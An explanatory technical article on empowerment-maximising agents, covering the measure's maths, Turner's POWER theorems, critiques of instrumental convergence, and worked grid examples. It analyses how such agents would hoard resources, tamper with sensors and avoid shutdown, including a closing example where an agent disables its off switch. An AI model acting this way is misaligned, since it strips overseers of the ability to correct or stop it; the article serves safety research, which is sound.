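# Resource acquisition, self-preservation and sensor tampering by empowerment-maximising agents

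## What empowerment is and how an agent maximises it

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change what its own sensors later read. Researchers in artificial life introduced it in 2005 as a motivation for agents and robots that have no particular task. An agent that maximises it seeks situations in which it could do many different things and perceive the difference. The objective doesn't refer to any goal, reward or other agent. However, money, working hardware and freedom from interference all widen what an agent can do, so an agent built to maximise its own empowerment might hoard resources, avoid shutdown or reduce the influence of other agents. It might also raise its empowerment by altering its own sensors and actuators.

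Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) themselves linked empowerment to the pursuit of power when they introduced the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They cited animals that strive for domination, people and states that strive for money and power, and board games such as Othello, where players do well to keep many moves open. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that anyone who does not know what to do should choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". They presented this as a useful general-purpose drive, not as a warning.

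### The channel from actions to sensors

The formal setting is the perception-action loop. At each time step, the agent reads its sensor and picks an action. The action and the current state of the rest of the world together produce the next state of the world, which determines the next sensor reading. Knowing how the world works is therefore enough to give the probability *p(s | a, r)* of each later reading *s* for each action *a* and world state *r*. Information theorists call such a table of probabilities a channel. A channel can also describe a noisy telephone line, but here the agent is both sender and receiver, with its actions as the input and its later sensor readings as the output.

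Mutual information is the average number of bits that a reading gives about the action that came before it. In symbols,

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

where *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the reading before one knows the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information depends on how the agent happens to behave. If an agent always walks north, its readings carry zero bits about its actions, because there was nothing to find out.

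Channel capacity removes that dependence. It is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could produce, so it belongs to the channel and not to the agent's habits. The *n*-step empowerment of a world state *r* is the capacity of the channel that runs from a whole sequence of *n* actions to the sensor reading after the last one:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\ S_{\text{after } n \text{ steps}} \mid r)$$

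The number *n* is the measuring horizon. In the usual version, the agent fixes the sequence of actions in advance and does not check its sensor along the way, which control engineers call open loop. Empowerment is zero when no sequence of actions makes any perceivable difference. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent has a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result, so it has no control over the world. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has one bit of empowerment.

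In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one reading. The second term of the formula, *H(S | A)*, is therefore zero, and empowerment is the largest entropy that the agent could give to its own readings. Entropy is highest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, which the agent could always arrange by picking one sequence for each reading and choosing among them with equal probability. Deterministic empowerment therefore equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can bring about, as *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows.

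Empowerment jointly measures an agent's ability to have an effect and its ability to perceive that effect. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives a simple example. An agent on an infinite grid can move up, down, left or right, and knows its coordinates. The four moves reliably lead to four different sensor readings, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the agent doesn't know where it starts, it can't predict any reading from its actions, and the empowerment it computes falls to zero, although it can move just as before.

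### The example grid

Klyubin and colleagues used a slightly larger set of actions, in a set-up that is convenient for worked examples. The agent lives on an unbounded square grid, has five actions (four moves and waiting), and has a sensor that reports its position. It can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells within *n* steps, so its *n*-step empowerment is log₂(2*n*² + 2*n* + 1).

| Measuring horizon *n* | Action sequences (5ⁿ) | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
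|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits |
| 50 | about 9 × 10³⁴ | 5,101 | 12.32 bits |

The second and third columns differ because the position sensor doesn't record the agent's route. At *n* = 5 the agent can choose from 3,125 action sequences, but they all end in one of 61 readings. The last column grows slowly because it is a logarithm. Going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies the reachable cells by about 84 but only roughly doubles the bits. Each extra bit means twice as many distinguishable outcomes, so a difference of half a bit means about 41% more.

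The two-step row shows what the maximisation in the formula does. If the agent picks among its 25 sequences at random, five of them bring it back to where it started and only one takes it two cells north, so the readings carry only 3.54 bits about where it chose to go. If it chooses sequences so that it is equally likely to end in each of the 13 cells, the readings carry the maximum of 3.70 bits.

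Every cell on the bare grid has the same empowerment, so a maximiser has no reason to move. Empowerment differs between cells once something in the world opens or closes options. In a ten-by-ten walled maze, Klyubin and colleagues computed 5-step empowerment values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 reachable cells from the worst position and 46 from the best.

### Why noise lowers the value

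Suppose that, in the one-step grid example, a gust of wind drops the agent on one of the five cells at random one time in five, whatever move it chose. The agent can still reach all five cells, but it now lands where it intended only 84% of the time. This leaves about 0.95 bits of uncertainty about where it will land after choosing a move. Subtracting that uncertainty reduces empowerment from 2.32 bits to 1.37, which is equivalent to having about 2.6 reliable options instead of five.

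Empowerment depends on both how many states an agent can reach and how reliably it can choose among them. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) calls these variety and controllability. A roulette wheel has many possible outcomes, but a gambler who cannot influence the wheel gets no empowerment from them.

The gust example is symmetrical enough to solve by hand. The general case is not, so researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, an iterative method for computing the capacity of a channel. It begins by giving all action sequences equal probability. It then calculates how far each sequence's distribution of outcomes differs from the average distribution over all sequences, shifts probability towards the sequences that differ most, and repeats until the capacity estimate settles. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, as the second column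 of the table above shows, so much of the technical literature consists of ways to approximate the answer.

### From a score to behaviour

An empowerment maximiser's policy is to move towards states with high empowerment scores. Salge and colleagues stress that the distribution over action sequences that achieves capacity serves only to score the current state, by describing what the agent could do from there. The agent does not act out this distribution. If it did, it would end up in a randomly chosen cell on the example grid.

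Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, use a cliff to illustrate the difference between having an option and using it. An agent may rate a place more highly because it could jump off the edge there, and still never jump. If the example grid has a cliff and the horizon is one step, an agent at the edge can make three moves on solid ground, wait, or step off. These actions have five distinguishable outcomes, which gives an empowerment of 2.32 bits. With a railing, walking into it has the same result as waiting, which leaves four outcomes and 2 bits. The option to jump therefore adds 0.32 bits, and the agent will choose an edge without a railing over an edge with one. But if the fall breaks the agent, every action at the bottom leads to the same sensor reading, so stepping off would reduce its empowerment from 2.32 bits to zero.

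Noise changes this because, with the gust from the earlier example, an agent at an unfenced edge has a 4% chance of falling at every step, even when it picks a safe action. One-step empowerment does not reflect this danger, since it is 1.37 bits both at the edge and on the ground further back. But a fall leaves the agent with zero bits from then on, so an agent that adds up its empowerment over many steps does better a little way back from the edge. Salge and Polani describe the same tendency to move away from the edge in general terms.

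How an agent uses empowerment to choose actions depends on how far ahead it plans. A greedy maximiser predicts the state each available action would lead to, computes that state's empowerment, and takes the action with the highest result. If an action could lead to several states, it averages their empowerment. It plans only one action ahead, although the empowerment of the next state already accounts for what the agent could do in the *n* steps after it.

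Maximising empowerment can be enough to produce behaviour that looks purposeful. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) simulated a pole hinged to a cart, a standard test in control engineering. The controller could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and the sensor reading was the angle of the pole after ten pushes. At each step the controller chose the push that led to the state with the higher 10-step empowerment. It balanced the pole, although nobody had specified balancing as the task. Near the upright position, small pushes can still send the pole to many different angles. Beyond a critical angle, no push can stop the fall, so empowerment is zero.

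Less expectedly, some states in which the pole leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical had about 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright position. An experimenter can set the system up in such a state, but the controller cannot get there and stay there with the pushes it has. Predicting an agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing which states it can reach and hold, as well as their empowerment values.

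The other kind of agent is a long-range planner, which maximises the discounted sum of empowerment over many future steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, \mathfrak{E}_n(r_t)\Big], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The planner uses the empowerment of each state in place of the reward used in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the discount factor γ sets how much later steps count. In a made-up example, the agent starts in a room with an empowerment of 3 bits. Next door is a passage of two cells with 2 bits each, and beyond it is a hall with 5 bits. The greedy maximiser compares 3 bits for waiting with 2 bits for entering the passage, so it waits forever. A planner with γ = 0.9 crosses, because the discounted total is 44.3 bits for crossing and 30 for waiting. With γ = 0.5 the totals are 5.5 and 6, so the planner stays.

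The measuring horizon *n* could be the same in all three cases, because the planning horizon is a separate setting. An agent that computes its empowerment over a few steps may still pursue it over hundreds. Salge and Polani mention an agent similar to the long-range planner, which computes the empowerment of every state, finds the highest and plans a route to it. They note that this is infeasible in general because there are too many states. Approximations have been reducing this computational limit.

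### From artificial life to machine learning

Klyubin and colleagues were addressing a problem in both biology and engineering. Natural selection gives an organism very sparse feedback, since a single mistake can kill it, and evolution cannot prepare a specific response for every situation. They conjectured that a utility function might make up for this if it were local, meaning that the agent can compute it from its immediate surroundings, and universal, meaning that the same formula applies to any body in any environment. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account would all count as more options.

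In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses: that organisms without a specific goal act as if they maximised empowerment, that evolution increases the empowerment of organisms, and that empowerment produces behaviour useful for a wide range of tasks in artificial agents. They say that no work had yet settled any of them. They also note that an empowerment maximiser will not seek out the state a designer wants if that state is not a highly empowered one.

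In artificial intelligence, empowerment is one of several intrinsic motivations, drives that come from the agent's own interaction with the world instead of from an external reward. The best-known others reward curiosity or progress in learning. Empowerment does not reward finding things out, so an agent that knows little about its environment has no reason to explore if its empowerment is already high in its current state. Empowerment also differs from POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of how well an optimal agent could do on average across many reward functions, because it is defined without a reward function.

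For about a decade, experiments on empowerment used small problems such as grids, mazes, pendulums and a simulated bicycle. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, then used deep neural networks to approximate the capacity and made empowerment the internal reward of a learning agent. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, review several later combinations of empowerment with reinforcement learning, including an equation similar to those of dynamic programming that trades empowerment off against ordinary reward. They add their own method for keeping an agent as empowered as possible while it pursues a set goal. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, gave an efficient algorithm for control problems and related empowerment to known properties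 of dynamical systems. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, a 2018 review, describes a turn towards settings with several agents, in which one agent acts on another's empowerment to support or oppose it.

Researchers have made only modest claims for the objective. Salge and Polani proposed empowerment as a guideline for robots that share space with people, but said that it does not give a complete account of ethical behaviour. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study machines that maximise a person's empowerment, but do not claim that this objective is safe by itself. They also use a more generous definition, in which the agent may react to what it observes along the way and the outcome is the whole path instead of the final reading. Counting the whole path is enough to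 raise the 5-step value on the example grid from 5.93 to 11.61 bits, because all 3,125 sequences now produce different paths.

### What the designer has to choose

Only the definition of the outcome changed in that last comparison, while the grid and the agent's abilities stayed the same. Nobody has to specify a goal for an empowerment-maximising agent, but someone still has to choose a horizon, a sensor variable and a forward model before empowerment can be calculated. The method therefore needs some tuning, despite its reputation for needing none.

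The measuring horizon, *n*, determines which features of the world can affect empowerment. A door six steps away contributes nothing to 5-step empowerment, so Klyubin and colleagues treat *n* as the foresight of the measure. A long-range planner also has a separate planning horizon.

The sensor variable determines what kind of control the agent accumulates. Early work mostly let the agent see the entire state of the world, so empowerment measured its influence over everything. Salge and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper that a designer can also use only part of the sensor input, so that an agent whose calculation includes only its location considers where it could go and ignores everything else. The outside world enters the formula only through the sensor's readings, which makes sensor tampering conceivable.

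The forward model is the agent's prediction of what its sensors will read after each sequence of actions. The agent cannot access its true empowerment, so it computes a value from this model, and a poor model gives a wrong value. Salge and colleagues describe a region that looks noisy to an agent only because the agent has not explored it. The agent therefore stays away, even though it might have had excellent control there. An agent can also overestimate its empowerment. In the cliff example, the agent avoids the edge only because it correctly predicts that the fall will break it. If its forward model predicted a soft landing and open ground at the bottom, stepping off the edge would score the same 2.32 bits as any other move.

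## Power sought as an end and power sought as a means

Most arguments that AI systems will seek power are about power as a means. An agent with some other goal, such as curing a disease, would be better able to achieve it with more control over the world. An empowerment maximiser's only goal is control, as registered by its own sensors. The argument that it will seek power therefore rests on different premises, and several well-known objections to the argument about means don't apply to it.

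### The instrumental argument

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would be useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Stephen Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The standard example is staying switched on, since a machine that is off can't fetch coffee or prove theorems. Acquiring resources, gathering information and keeping options open are other candidates.

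In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares formalised part of this mathematically. At each step, their agent allocates resources among separate regions of its world. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how one step's allocation produces the next step's resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney objects that results with such specific assumptions give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations.

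Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, assume less about the environment. They use a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each transition. A reward function attaches a number to every state. They define the POWER of a state *s* as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

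Here *V\** is the discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect from *s* onwards if its reward function were *R*, and the formula averages this over reward functions drawn from a distribution *D*. It subtracts *R(s)* because the agent can't influence its current state. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two rooms has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

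These values depend on *D*. If every reward function in *D* rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove claims about "most" reward functions. They take any distribution of reward functions and consider all the variants made by reassigning the same rewards to different states. One state has more POWER than another for "most" reward functions if at least as many variants give it more POWER as give it less. This doesn't predict which reward functions people will write, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones.

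The theorems rest on symmetries in the environment. In the simplest case, two states are compared by the patterns of future state visits that the agent could produce from each. If swapping the labels of some states turns every worthwhile pattern available from *s′* into one available from *s*, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s′* for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. A similar result holds for actions. If the futures after going right contain a relabelled copy of the futures after going left, then going right tends to lead to more POWER and to be optimal, under side conditions such as the agent having no other route to the states in question.

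Turner and colleagues call these symmetries hard to satisfy. They get more widely applicable results for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the state or cycle they end up in matters. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes, optimal agents tend to end up in the larger set. In most environments, shutdown is only one of many outcomes, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

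Power-seeking is not optimal by definition. In one small environment in the paper, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with 2/3. Yet with independent random rewards, the action leading to more POWER is optimal only a third of the time, because although that state is better on average, going there is a detour for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues prove that, under the symmetry conditions, optimal agents that fully observe a finite environment tend to keep their options open. They conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They add that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER would disempower others.

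### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner and colleagues' theorems about POWER do not automatically apply to empowerment maximisers. Both measures tend to be higher in states with more open options, but a state can have more POWER than another and still have less empowerment.

Turner and colleagues compare two states. From one, the agent can choose an intermediate stop and a later destination independently, but from the other it can't. The agent can reach the same number of states at each step from either one, so empowerment is equal at every horizon, but POWER is higher in the state where the choices are independent.

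The ranking can even reverse, as in this made-up example. From hall A, the agent must enter one of three rooms and stay there forever. From hall B, it must enter one of four pairs of rooms, always through the same door for each pair, and then alternate between the two rooms at every step. The sensor reports which room the agent is in, and each room's reward is again an independent random number between 0 and 1.

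| | Hall A (three rooms) | Hall B (four pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment at any horizon | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER, γ close to 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| POWER, γ close to 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

After any number of steps, an agent that starts in hall A could be in any of three rooms and one that starts in hall B could be in any of four, so an empowerment maximiser prefers B. A patient reward maximiser does better in A, because in B it collects the average of two rooms' rewards, and the two rooms in a pair rarely both have high rewards. An impatient reward maximiser cares only about the next room, so it prefers B, because the best of four random rewards is higher on average than the best of three.

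Turner and colleagues suggest repairing empowerment by measuring the channel from actions to whole trajectories, which would break the tie in their example. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a similar path-based definition. Measuring trajectories would not change the ranking of the halls, since A still offers three and B four. Empowerment counts the outcomes that an agent can tell apart but does not measure how good the best of them is likely to be, so a theorem about POWER does not automatically apply to empowerment.

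### When empowerment is the final goal

The argument for an empowerment maximiser doesn't need those theorems, because it involves only one goal and so doesn't depend on what most goals have in common. The agent chooses actions that lead to states of high measured empowerment. If, according to its forward model, one action leads to higher empowerment than the alternatives, the agent takes that action.

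The second premise has to be checked separately for each behaviour. For example, money adds nothing to empowerment if the sensor measures only position and money can't help the agent reach more positions within the horizon. So the argument shows that the agent will seek empowerment, but whether this amounts to power in the everyday sense depends on the sensor, the horizon and the environment.

A second difference is that an agent with another final goal eventually gives up power to achieve that goal. Suppose an object lies at the end of a corridor one cell wide on the example grid. Open ground offers 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment. At the end of the corridor the agent can only stay or step back, which gives 1 bit. An agent that wants the object gives up the 1.32 bits because it valued the options only as ways of getting things like the object. An empowerment maximiser has no reason to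 enter the corridor, whether it is greedy or plans far ahead.

Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI alignment, considers an AI driven purely by self-empowerment to be selfish and therefore dangerous. He proposes that AI should maximise people's empowerment instead, although he concedes that such a system would probably also need some drive for its own empowerment at the start. He argues from instrumental convergence that, over a long enough period, whatever gives people more options also serves the values they turn out to have, for a wide class of values.

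Critics replied that an AI aiming to empower people would want them to accumulate resources and never spend them. It might even prefer to turn them into people who want power for its own sake, and then their original values would no longer matter. Another critic imagined a person whose every action passes through an encryption device, and the scrambled output decides the fate of the universe. This person would have enormous influence but could not steer it towards anything good. Cannell answered that empowerment and human values conflict mainly in the short term, where an AI could rely on learned human values.

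The objection about spending is stronger against an agent that seeks its own empowerment. Cannell's convergence claim is plausible for someone who will eventually use their options, because saving can then serve many different plans. An agent whose final goal is empowerment has no later use for its options, so it would never willingly trade them for anything else.

### Which objections carry over

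*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often merge. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

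That reply works because most agents have several goals. A pure empowerment maximiser has nothing to weigh against empowerment, so if it finds power useful, it pursues it. If a designer makes empowerment one term among several, for example as a bonus added to an ordinary reward, the agent may find power useful without pursuing it, depending on the relative weights.

Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems will have badly misspecified goals. He grants that goals could go dramatically wrong if designers had to write them as simple instructions, but he expects capable systems to understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it would do as an agent. His argument also doesn't cover empowerment maximisers, because their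 objective is the kind of simple, hard-coded formula that he grants could go wrong.

Thorstad's main technical objection to Turner and colleagues concerns the reshuffling of rewards. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Many reshufflings of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but he points out that the agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled ones. To predict anything about real agents, one would have to argue that they could easily have ended up with the reshuffled values. The objection doesn't apply to an empowerment maximiser, because its objective is known and the argument about its behaviour doesn't rely on counting reward functions.

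Another of Thorstad's objections still applies in an altered form. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, in which every state leads directly to every other but none leads out. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland, so designers could contain agents by offering it. If defenders of the theorems reply that a sophisticated agent would see the states as much the same, they give up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

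An empowerment maximiser can't make that reply. If its sensor distinguishes the sheep, 64 connected states with an action leading to each provide 6 bits of empowerment. Open ground on the example grid provides 5.93 bits at a five-step horizon, so the agent prefers Dreamland, even though it can never leave. With a 50-step horizon, Dreamland would need at least 5,102 states to provide more empowerment than open ground. A designer might exploit this preference to keep such an agent somewhere harmless, but it also means that the agent's preferences can fail to match any sensible notion of control.

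It remains unproven that keeping options open would lead either kind of agent to harm people. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues argue that agents would avoid shutdown, but the disputed claim is that agents would disempower humanity. He also cites Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The same could be true for an empowerment maximiser if other agents make more outcomes available to it than they prevent.

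Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He considers an agent whose preferences over final outcomes are random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks which of two positions it would choose. If one position offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, plus others, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it. If one range includes the other only after the outcomes are relabelled, the guarantee is generally weaker, and the agent may be no more likely to choose the larger range than the smaller.

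Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so these comparisons often don't apply. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could predict the choices of such agents without further assumptions about their preferences. His proof compares two kinds of influence. For example, if there are ten possible outcomes, an agent in position X can rule out one and gets one of the other nine at random, while an agent in position Y can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally should choose X, because there it always avoids the bad outcome, compared with 11 times out of 12 in Y. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose Y, where it gets that outcome a quarter of the time instead of a ninth.

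This problem does not arise for an empowerment maximiser, because empowerment assigns a number to every state and so always gives a ranking. If each outcome produces a distinct sensor reading, X has a channel capacity of 0.152 bits and Y has 0.133, so the agent chooses X. Predicting the agent's choices no longer requires knowing what it ultimately wants, but it does require knowing its horizon, sensor and forward model.

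Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to pursue it. If an empowerment maximiser's sensor has *K* possible readings, the agent's empowerment can't exceed log₂ *K* bits, and it reaches that limit only when it can reliably produce every reading. Absolute power over its own readings is therefore the maximum of its objective, not just a means to it.

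He leaves open when one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. It doesn't always, since in a group of people who would each defer to anyone's choice of pizza toppings, everyone has absolute power over the order at the same time. The question is also open for empowerment maximisers. Both arguments also assume, without establishing it, that the agent optimises its objective competently. The argument from empowerment covers fewer systems, because it applies only to agents whose final goal is empowerment. Its greater certainty matters less if few people build such agents.

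### Whether universal AI maximises empowerment

The argument would cover many more systems if every sufficiently capable agent maximised empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a claim of this kind about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience and plans over all possible sequences of actions, which no real computer could do. A variant, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan.

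Variational empowerment is an approximation that avoids computing the mutual information between actions and outcomes directly. It uses a learned distribution *q*, which guesses the agent's actions from what happened afterwards. Hayashi and Takahashi split it into two parts, which in simplified notation are

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{var}}=\max_q\big[-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big]+I(A;S).$$

The divergence *D* measures how far *q* is from the true distribution *p*. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The second part is the mutual information itself. They interpret *p* as the optimal policy and *q* as Self-AIXI's current mixture of policies, so the divergence shrinks as the agent learns. They conclude that when it reaches zero, variational empowerment is at its maximum and the reward-optimal agent is also an empowerment maximiser.

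The decomposition doesn't support that conclusion. The maximisation is over *q*, which appears only in the divergence. For any fixed *p*, variational empowerment is a lower bound on the mutual information, so a vanishing divergence means only that the bound is tight, and the mutual information may still be small.

Suppose the agent is on open ground in the example grid and picks its five actions with equal probability, so the mutual information is 2.32 bits. Before it has learned anything, its best guess is that all five actions are equally likely whatever it observes. The divergence is then also 2.32 bits, and the bound is zero. Once the agent has learned which reading follows from which action, the divergence falls to zero and the bound rises to 2.32 bits. At the end of the corridor, where the agent stays or leaves with equal probability, the same learning raises the bound from zero to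 1 bit. Nothing in this process moves the agent from the corridor to open ground, where the mutual information is higher.

If the reward is at the end of the corridor, learning has the opposite effect. The optimal policy goes there and stays, so an agent that converges on it gives up empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi's account implies this, since they say Self-AIXI recovers AIXI's reward-optimal behaviour in the limit. Treating *p* as the optimal policy is also a problem, because the reward-optimal policy generally isn't the distribution over actions that achieves channel capacity. If it always takes the same action, the mutual information is zero. Hayashi and Takahashi's softened policy gives every action some probability, which avoids an exact zero but doesn't maximise information.

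The paper illustrates its view with an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, and argues that an empowerment seeker would prefer the one with more control. This is true of an agent that receives a separate bonus for empowerment, but the paper doesn't show that universal AI has one, and it presents no experiments. If AIXI seeks power, it still does so instrumentally, because power helps it collect reward.

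### How a means can become an end

An agent might still come to seek power as an end by accident, if training rewards it for something its designers valued only as a means. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when a reward function confuses means with ends. A state's reward measures how good it is to be in that state, while its value also includes the rewards expected later. They say that a learned reward function conflates the two when it is a weighted average of the true reward and the value, up to shifting and scaling.

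The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0 and rarely manages to leave it. When it does, it reaches the instrumental goal, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward *M* before returning to the common state. Under the best policy, the agent always moves on to the terminal goal.

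If *M* = 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step, always moving on earns an average of about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward function assigns +1 to the instrumental goal instead of −1, because people regard reaching it as progress. Staying at the instrumental goal then earns a learned reward of 1 per step, while moving on earns about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible result in this environment.

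Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight conflation leads to this result if *M* is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. The danger arises when the real goal is hard to revisit but a useful, unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat or prolong.

Marklund and colleagues also show how means and ends can be conflated. In a common method of reward learning, people compare short pieces of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they judge only the rewards within each piece. But people also consider what a situation is likely to lead to. If they do this as Marklund and colleagues model it, and compare single steps from the same starting state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so states that are only means to reward are rewarded as ends.

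Experiments with video games provide some evidence for the mechanism. Marklund and colleagues cite Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

The same mistake could plausibly occur with power, because people often approve of money, access and open options for what these make possible later. If the comparisons came from people with many different goals, the learned reward might even resemble an average of their value functions, which is roughly what POWER measures. This conjecture goes beyond the paper. Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical example is about self-preservation, and their theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state environment. The Atari agent also came to favour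 one particular rung of one ladder, not options in general. An agent that came to seek power as an end in this way might hoard whatever its training happened to reward, such as money or access to computers, without maximising empowerment as the formula defines it.

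## Self-preservation and avoidance of shutdown

For an agent with an ordinary goal, staying on is a means to that goal. An empowerment maximiser has a more direct reason to stay on. Once it is shut down, all of its actions have the same result, so its empowerment is zero. The agent prefers states with higher empowerment, so it avoids shutdown.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) claims that empowerment is zero in terminal states, in which an agent's sensors, actuators and decision-making no longer work. This follows from the definition of empowerment, because every action in such a state leads back to the same state. Empowerment is zero even if the sensor reading varies. If a thermometer on a dead robot goes on fluctuating with the weather, the reading is equally uncertain whatever the robot does, so the two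 entropy terms in the formula are equal and cancel.

Channel capacity can't be negative, so zero is also the lowest possible empowerment. An empowerment maximiser that is already stuck without any influence may be indifferent to permanent shutdown, but it never prefers it. Some reward maximisers do prefer shutdown. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes an agent from earlier work whose rewards are zero in its shutdown state and negative everywhere else. If it knows its environment and acts optimally, it shuts itself down as soon as it can. A designer could make a long-range planner do the same by subtracting a large constant from its score for every step it stays on, but the planner would then no longer be maximising empowerment.

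### What a risk of shutdown costs

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of being switched off at every step on the example grid, regardless of its position or action. Once off, it stays off, and its sensor gives one fixed reading that matches no cell. The agent's forward model accounts for all of this correctly.

The chance that the agent is still on after *n* steps is 0.98ⁿ. If it is on, the reading shows which cell it chose. If it is off, the reading carries no information about its choice, because shutdown was equally likely for every sequence of actions. Information theorists call this an erasure channel, since each message either arrives intact or disappears. Its capacity is the capacity without erasure multiplied by the chance that the message arrives:

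$$\mathfrak{E}_n = 0.98^n \,\log_2(2n^2+2n+1)$$

| Measuring horizon *n* | Empowerment without the risk | Empowerment with the risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 bits | 2.28 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 5 | 5.93 bits | 5.36 bits | 0.57 bits |
| 15 | 8.91 bits | 6.58 bits | 2.33 bits |
| 50 | 12.32 bits | 4.49 bits | 7.83 bits |

With this risk, empowerment peaks at a horizon of 15 steps. For each step beyond that, the growing chance of shutdown lowers empowerment by more than the newly reachable cells raise it.

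Suppose the agent can disable the switch with its next action and will never get another chance. Over a five-step horizon, its empowerment is 5.93 bits in the state where the switch is disabled and 5.36 bits in every other possible next state. If nothing else differs, a greedy maximiser disables the switch.

The agent may have to give up some freedom of movement to protect itself, for example if it can do so only by locking itself in a room. With a five-step horizon, it would accept the room only if it could still reach at least 42 cells there, compared with 61 outside. With a 50-step horizon, a room of 23 cells would be enough, even though the agent could reach 5,101 cells on the open grid.

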